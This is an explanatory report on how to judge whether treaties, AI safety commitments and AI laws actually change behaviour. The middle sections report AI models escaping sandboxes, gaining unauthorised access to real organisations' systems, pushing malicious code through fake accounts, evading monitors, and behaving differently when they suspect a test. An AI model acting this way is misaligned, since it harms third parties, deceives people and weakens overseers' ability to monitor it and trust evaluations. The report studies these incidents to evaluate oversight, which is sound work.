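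Matching cannot correct for a motive that nobody has measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, describe an American experiment on whether phone calls raise voter turnout. After one researcher used matching to repair flaws in the data, the original experimenters applied the same technique to two groups of people who had never received a call. The estimated difference in turnout was still 5.6 percentage points, although the true effect had to be zero. This kind of check, called a placebo test, is one of the few ways to detect hidden bias.

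Braumoeller and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the IMF data with a model that allowed for hidden motives but made looser assumptions about their statistical form.

| Analysis | How it dealt with selection | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controlled for measured differences | Up to 27 points, fading after a few years |
| von Stein | Modelled hidden motives | 13 points at first, then almost none |
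| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched similar countries | 24.2 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Modelled hidden motives with looser assumptions | 5.9 points on average, lasting about a decade |

The new model also estimated that signing would have changed behaviour by 10.5 points in countries that had not signed, nearly twice as much as in those that had. Countries with less to change were more likely to sign, as von Stein had argued, but signing still made some difference, as Simmons had argued.

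All four analyses found some constraint, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than four, even though they used about 3,000 yearly observations of a practice that governments carried on openly. Fuhrmann and Lupu had much poorer data on the Nonproliferation Treaty, so their estimate of 83 percent is probably even less certain.

### Human rights

Lupu had earlier applied his method, which infers governments' preferences from the other treaties they ratify, to three United Nations human rights treaties. In a 2013 article, he found that joining the convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights. He found no significant effect for the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights.

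The women's convention may have worked better, but changes to a country's laws on work or marriage are also easier to observe than torture by its police. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors have become more demanding over time, so a government that tortures less can receive the same score as before. Studies that don't correct for this will miss the improvement.

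Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that a test can also find an effect where none exists if it treats each year of a country's record as independent evidence.

### The 2022 review

Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years collecting the quantitative research on whether treaties work and published the results in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

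The team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

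The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned in advance to compare treaties by field and by enforcement, so they are less likely to have searched the data for a striking pattern. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the brief gives only harder penalties as examples. Transparency rules also work largely by exposing governments to shame, so the contrast between enforcement and transparency depends partly on what the team counted as enforcement.

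A more basic problem is that the review's method can score a small effect above a large one. No common unit exists for child labour, sulphur and trade, so the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A treaty that cuts a harm by 10 points, with a standard error of 8, gets a Z of 1.25, while one that cuts it by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.25, gets a Z of 4. The second result is more certain, but the first treaty may have done ten times as much good. Trade data are plentiful and precise, which by itself would help trade treaties score well.

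The review also has the weaknesses of the studies it combines. It associates the Convention on the Rights of the Child with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Every country except the United States has joined that convention, most within a few years of its adoption in 1989. Researchers therefore had few non-members to compare and could easily have mistaken other changes of the 1990s for effects of the convention.

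Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments more than the later legal steps do. But selection would produce the same pattern. If governments sign when they are already changing course, as von Stein found at the IMF, the largest change will appear around the signature whether or not the treaty caused it.

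The finding on enforcement fits Mitchell's evidence on tankers, which ports could detain, and the argument by Downs and colleagues that demanding treaties need penalties. But it comes from comparing treaties with different purposes, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply. It also covers only what is written into a treaty, so the Nonproliferation Treaty would count as having oversight and little enforcement, despite the American threats that backed it.

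## What can be learned when the feared event is rare or has never happened?

Sulphur emissions, oil discharges and payment restrictions were common enough to count, so researchers could check whether a treaty made a difference. Nobody can do this for a nuclear war between great powers or a catastrophe caused by AI, because neither has happened. The absence of such an event is usually only very weak evidence that a policy worked.

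### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose five AI developers each run a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and a policy halves that risk. Over ten years the five accumulate 50 developer-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is:

without the policy: 0.98^50 ≈ 0.364

with the policy: 0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

Ten years without the event would be unsurprising whether the policy halves the risk or does nothing, but they are 1.66 times as probable if it halves the risk. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds of a belief by it gives the updated odds. Someone who starts with even odds that the policy halves the risk rather than doing nothing ends with odds of 1.66 to 1, or 62 percent. A sceptic who starts at 20 percent ends at 29 percent, so the two remain about as far apart as before.

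Additional quiet years strengthen the evidence slowly. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 only after 59 of them, and even if the policy worked, the chance of going that long without a catastrophe would be only 5 percent. A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence. If exactly one occurred in the first ten years, the person who started with even odds should still put the chance that the policy halves the risk at 45 percent.

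Statisticians call this problem low power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. To distinguish a 2 percent yearly risk from a 1 percent risk with 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, they would need about 2,300 developer-years with the policy and as many without it. Five developers would take about 460 years to produce each set of data.

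The value of a clean record also depends on how dangerous the world was to begin with, which is usually the point in dispute.

| Yearly risk per developer without the policy | Chance of ten quiet years without the policy | Chance if the policy halves the risk | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 1.03 |
| 2% | 36% | 61% | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 15 |

Ten years without a catastrophe are strong evidence that the policy worked only if a catastrophe was almost certain without it. They also support another possibility, that the risk was always only 0.1 percent and the policy did nothing. The record favours that explanation over one in which the policy halved a 2 percent risk, by about 1.6 to 1. Kennedy's forecast leaves the same ambiguity.

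### How high the risk could still be

A record with no events puts an upper bound on the risk. If an event has a chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after zero events in *n* trials, analysts can say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

For 50 developer-years, the ceiling is 6 percent a year, three times the risk assumed in the example. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, which gives a ceiling of about 3.7 percent a year. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 3 percent, and at that rate a nuclear attack would be more likely than not within 23 years.

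The rule assumes that the trials resemble the situation people care about. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether three models from the AI company Anthropic would sabotage research and found no instances. It called this encouraging but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the tests might miss this. More runs of the same tests would lower the calculated ceiling on the rate of sabotage but would not remove that doubt. A ceiling for one model also doesn't apply to its successors, and developers replace their models every few months.

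### Disasters that would leave no observers

A clean record may mean even less if the disaster would have killed everyone. Survivors always look back on a history without human extinction, however large the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people who estimate such risks from the historical record will therefore tend to underestimate them. They called this the "anthropic shadow".

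The argument, applied to the five developers, is that anyone able to check the record was certain to find it clean. Both probabilities, and therefore the likelihood ratio, would then be 1, so survival would not be evidence.

The main reply, which the philosopher Teruji Thomas and others have defended, is that nobody was certain to survive the ten years. Someone alive at the start has a 36 percent chance of surviving them without the policy and a 61 percent chance with it, so the ratio is still 1.66. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad when every marksman misses. He could not wonder why they missed unless he had survived, but his survival is still good evidence that they meant to miss.

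The reply is convincing for risks that people have lived through. It is more contested for disasters that could have happened before humans existed, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. The argument applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them, and most of the nuclear wars and AI catastrophes that governments worry about would leave many survivors.

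### Near misses and precursors

Because the harm is too rare to count, analysts measure something more common in its place, called an indicator. Indicators include near misses, test results and precursor events (smaller failures of the kind that could lead to a disaster).

Suppose developers have 200 near misses a year, and one in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. There would be one catastrophe every five years on average, so it could take decades of counting catastrophes to detect a policy that halved the risk. A fall from 200 near misses to 100 would be obvious within a year. But that fall halves the risk only if one in 1,000 near misses still leads to a catastrophe. If the policy eliminated only the mildest near misses, the risk would hardly change.

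An indicator is useful only if its link to the harm is known. Inspectors who measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium can use physics to calculate how much further enrichment a bomb would take. Nobody can similarly calculate the probability of catastrophe from an AI model's misconduct.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a near miss. While AISI was testing how well models could attack simulated computer networks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrongly treated software maintained by a real developer as a target. It submitted malicious code and then used fake accounts to press for its approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), another developer spotted the danger, but the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Nobody approved the code. AISI (2026) found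 no real-world harm but still called the incident serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21 percent. That is far too many to dismiss as a freak event, and it is good evidence that a model can do such things. It is weaker evidence of how often a model would do them, and it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products. Some of the exercises also had faulty instructions that put the intended route to a solution off limits.

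### When reports rise because people look harder

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and how many people detect:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose a policy reduces actual incidents from 100 to 80 a year, while better monitoring raises the share detected from 20 to 50 percent. Reported incidents would double from 20 to 40, and a reader of the published figures would conclude that the policy had failed. Any law that requires developers to report incidents can produce this pattern.

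To correct for this, analysts need a separate estimate of the share of incidents detected, which they can get by searching twice with independent methods. If a second search of the first year finds 30 incidents, and only six of them were among the 20 already reported, the reporting system apparently catches about 20 percent. Dividing 20 reports by 0.2 gives an estimated total of 100. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident.

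Something similar happened at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the disclosure prompted Anthropic to look back through its own records.

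A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did, found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

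The number of known incidents therefore rose from none to four because people searched for them. Anyone who dated the incidents by their disclosure would think things suddenly got worse in the summer, although at least one incident was already half a year old. The larger scan makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked many similar cases, but the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged, so both scans may have missed some of the same kinds of cases.

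Detection can also get worse, which makes a policy look better than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, AISI had models try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. If companies relied on a monitor like this one, reported escapes could fall while actual escapes rose.

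### Models that suspect a test

An indicator should also not change just because someone is watching it. Psychologists have long known that people may behave differently when observed, and Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* raises the same concern about AI. For example, a model might be more honest than usual when it identifies a task as an honesty test.

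In late 2026, a model's suspicion that it was being tested made a large apparent improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's own tests before the release, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of runs.

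*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests models for sandbox escape. The model gets a routine task in a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The task may be made urgent, but the model is never authorised to leave. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7 percent of cases, and the newest models, including Mythos 5.2, did so in between 0.6 and 1.6 percent.

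With that many scenarios, chance cannot explain the fall. But the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of cases. These results are much less reassuring about whether models respect a boundary than about what they do after crossing it.

Some of the improvement could come from caution during a test. In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and its overall rate of 3.1 percent comes entirely from the scenarios where it does not suspect one.

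| Share of scenarios in which suspicion makes the model hold back | Rate of misbehaviour in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If the figure were 92 percent, the newer model would be no better than Mythos 5 when it did not suspect it was being watched. AISI's figure is higher, at 96 percent, so the test results alone cannot rule out that the whole improvement was an effect of being watched.

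That reading is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the 43 percent in the table from Anthropic's report on the model, which used a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal states during a broad audit of its behaviour and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. The share was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. If both models had misbehaved equally often when unaware, and never when aware, the rise from 35 to 43 percent would have cut misuse only from 12.7 percent to about 11 percent. The actual figure was 1.6 percent or less. The calculation is rough because the audit and the sandbox test used different scenarios, but it suggests that much of the improvement was real.

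*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also treats noticing a test and reacting to it as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. But a model's output is an incomplete guide to whether it has recognised a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts and asked which were which. The models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

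Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may misbehave if it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes it is being tested may do harm in the real world. Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust, because the model may behave well only in tests.

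*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. It is more informative to measure how that awareness affects behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in about 3 percent of scenarios after such an adjustment, test awareness would be a poor explanation for the fall in misbehaviour. But cheema notes that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

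XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models much less aggressive in reruns of the July incident. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised the evaluation. If better training was the cause, a law or pledge deserves credit only to the extent that Anthropic would have trained its models differently without it.

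## Have AI safety commitments and laws changed what developers do?

AI safety commitments and laws have clearly changed what developers publish. In a few cases they have also changed how companies protect or use AI systems, but nobody has shown that they have reduced harm. Evidence about a measure can show change at three levels: paper (the policies and reports that companies write), practice (what they do) and risk (how likely or severe the harm is). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was still too early in February 2026 to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect practice or risk.

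### The measures and their status

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous behaviour before release and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

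At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a few more joined them later. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

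California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Highest level at which there is good evidence of an effect |
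|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Never withdrawn, but nobody monitors them | None |
| Seoul commitments | Twelve companies have published frameworks | Paper |
| Companies' own frameworks | In use, though companies have weakened many pledges | Practice, in at least one case |
| EU code for general-purpose models | In use | Paper |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
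| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Paper |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None yet |
| New York City's hiring-software law | In force since July 2023 | Practice, in at least one case |

### What the scorecards count

Wang and colleagues assessed the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every item. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

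Companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was either 17 or 23 percent, depending on whether Palantir gets no marks, as in the paper's text, or full marks, as in its table.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

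A company can also score high without having done anything new. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent, but half of them got credit because they made no models that produce sound or images. Every company had reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Signing two months earlier can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect like the one that makes treaties hard to judge. They had no non-signatories for comparison. They recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether it changed their behavior.

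*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the text of the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The low scores are not surprising, because the standard was deliberately demanding for a young industry.

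These scores measure only companies' written policies, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a short policy. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that uses evidence beyond the frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

The most recent large scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

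The index covers what companies do as well as what they put in writing, because its evidence includes test results and a survey of the companies. But the experts compared each company with an ideal standard, so Anthropic could have earned its whole grade by doing things it already wanted to do.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The Seoul commitments led some companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so those can't be credited to it. But the signatories had promised to publish by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published within about a week of that date, most likely because of the deadline.

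Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives weaker evidence. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed in Seoul, and five of those had published a framework by mid-2026. The non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not. Three of the signatories had published theirs before the summit. Of the other four, Meta and xAI had a framework, while Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai did not. Excluding the three early publishers leaves six companies, far too few to show an effect even if they had been randomly assigned to sign or not.

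The comparison for the EU's code is no clearer. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 but rose from sixth to fourth place in the index a year later, while Mistral signed and came last. These rankings are weak evidence against the code because the AI Act applies to both companies whether or not they sign, and Mistral is much smaller. Signatories also send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public has not seen.

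*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what developers disclose, offers somewhat better evidence. Its researchers concluded that the code had come too late to affect how much companies disclosed that year, but they found signs that it had changed the content of some disclosures. This finding calls for some caution because one of the project's leaders had helped write the code. Even if it is right, it shows only a change in what companies disclosed, not in how they developed or deployed their models.

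### Releases that a rule changed

A changed release is better evidence that commitments affect practice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for its weights and extra filters against help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The company's safety framework required those protections once a model crossed a certain threshold, and the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. Anthropic had chosen the rule itself, so it might have added similar protections without putting the rule in writing. But the written rule probably made them harder to skip when it was unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold.

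xAI's framework seems to have made no difference to what the company did. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report describing a model and its tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework on tests of hacking ability. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final framework, published in August.

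A binding order can have a much more visible effect. On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and new privacy options. The order clearly caused the interruption, since ChatGPT remained available in most other countries. But the order enforced a privacy law, so it is weak evidence about whether a safety law would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

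### Pledges that companies weakened

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on. Based on Downs and colleagues' work on treaties, one would expect this kind of promise to fail without enforcement.

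When a company weakens a safety pledge, that is still some evidence that the original pledge constrained it, because a company has little reason to weaken a promise that places no burden on it. The change also shows that the constraint lasted only while the company was willing to accept it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent had been weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48 percent. These are simple counts, so dropping a promise to pause carries the same weight as adding a promise to publish a summary.

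The totals below add up Zhu's results for individual revisions to compare those made before and after SB 53 took effect.

| Change to a commitment | Six revisions before 1 January 2026 | Six revisions since |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 113 | 117 |
| Strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Added | 52 | 121 |

Before the law, weakened commitments outnumbered strengthened and new ones by 113 to 84. Since then, strengthened and new commitments have outnumbered weakened ones by 166 to 117. This reversal is weak evidence that the law had an effect, because it depends on Meta's 2026 revision, which added 57 commitments. Without that revision, weakened commitments would still lead by 106 to 96.

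California also requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu measured how often a reader could learn of a particular change from the developer's own account of the revision. Developers failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes before the law and 67 percent after it. With only three revisions before the law and five after, we can't conclude that it made disclosure worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

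Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did all the independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies under study. Agreement was good on whether a commitment had weakened but lower on whether a company had clearly announced the change.

### California's first year

California's SB 53 has led developers to publish new documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and one of its clauses follows the statute's wording almost exactly. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Because those deadlines were close together, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to SB 53.

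It is less clear that companies follow their written commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In its framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of human control, and to assign each a tier from one to three. The company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

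OpenAI is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project says that policy has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have done the missing assessment without publishing it. Investigators with access to internal records could find out, but outsiders can see only that the promised tiers are absent.

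The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Developers write the rules that the state then enforces, so a vague promise is much less likely to expose them to fines than a precise one. This could explain some of the weakening of commitments in 2026. It fits Anthropic less well, because the company made its largest cuts to its older voluntary policy after it published the separate compliance framework.

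*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats producing evidence as a main purpose of SB 53. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this view, making companies disclose what they know should help governments write better rules later. By that standard, the law can succeed before it prevents any harm if it reveals things the public would not otherwise have learned.

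The most serious known incident of the law's first year, the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was a poor result by that standard. According to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not cover the incident, so it does not explain why OpenAI disclosed it. The next month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The incident seems to have prompted this change in position, and the law seems to have had a smaller effect on how OpenAI handled the incident.

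New York State's RAISE Act will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November it opened registration, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Any effect so far would have to come from developers preparing to comply.

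### Hiring software in New York City

Researchers have studied one AI law, New York City's Local Law 144, more directly. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias. They must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for employers' audits and notices a few months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 students to act as job seekers and gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to look for both. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

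The law applies only to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If a manager treats a computer's score as one factor among many, the employer may not have to do anything. The 95 percent of employers with no audit online may therefore include some that use no such tool, some that decided their tool does not count, and some that are breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to comply.

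The compliance rate depends on how many employers use covered tools, which nobody outside those companies knows. The table assumes that all 14 employers with an audit had to post one.

| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Number of employers | Share of those that posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 100% |
| 20% | 53 | 26% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 80% | 214 | 7% |

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, 23 of them saying the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. By its own account, then, the law changed what it did. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown, because the human reviewers who took over may also be biased, and no law requires employers to audit them.

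The published audits also cannot show whether bias fell. They report impact ratios, each of which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the level under which an American rule of thumb suggests possible discrimination. But auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad result could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, while not posting it risked only a modest fine that the city rarely imposed.

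A later review suggests that New York City missed breaches of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group, according to the website *Local Law 144 statistics*. Public audits also remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every published audit report and had found 44 by November 2024.

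### The EU's postponed duties

The EU may offer a better comparison because it postponed part of its AI Act. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

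For eight months, then, the duties will bind developers of stand-alone systems but not makers of products with built-in AI. Suppose the share that test their systems for bias rises from 30 to 70 percent among the first group between 2026 and early 2028, and from 50 to 60 percent among the second. The estimated effect of the duties would be:

(70 − 30) − (60 − 50) = 30 percentage points

This method is called difference-in-differences. As with the sulphur protocol, it works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount anyway.

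That condition may well fail. A hospital scanner already has to pass safety checks that hiring software does not, and the two industries may adopt AI at different speeds. Product makers will also know that their deadline is eight months away. If they start testing early, the gap will shrink and the duties will seem to have had less effect than they did.

Comparing the delay with the period after it would be harder still. Many developers had begun preparing for August 2026 before the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so their behaviour during the delay does not show what they would have done without a law. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. If testing improves once they appear, the standards could have caused some of the improvement even if the duties have no effect. Privacy and discrimination law will also apply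 in both periods. Developers will partly decide whether their systems count as high-risk, so researchers may not know how many systems the duties should cover, as in New York City.

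## Have export controls on AI chips slowed the spread of advanced AI?

American export controls have very probably left Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. It is harder to show how much weaker this has made their models, and nobody has shown that it has made AI safer.

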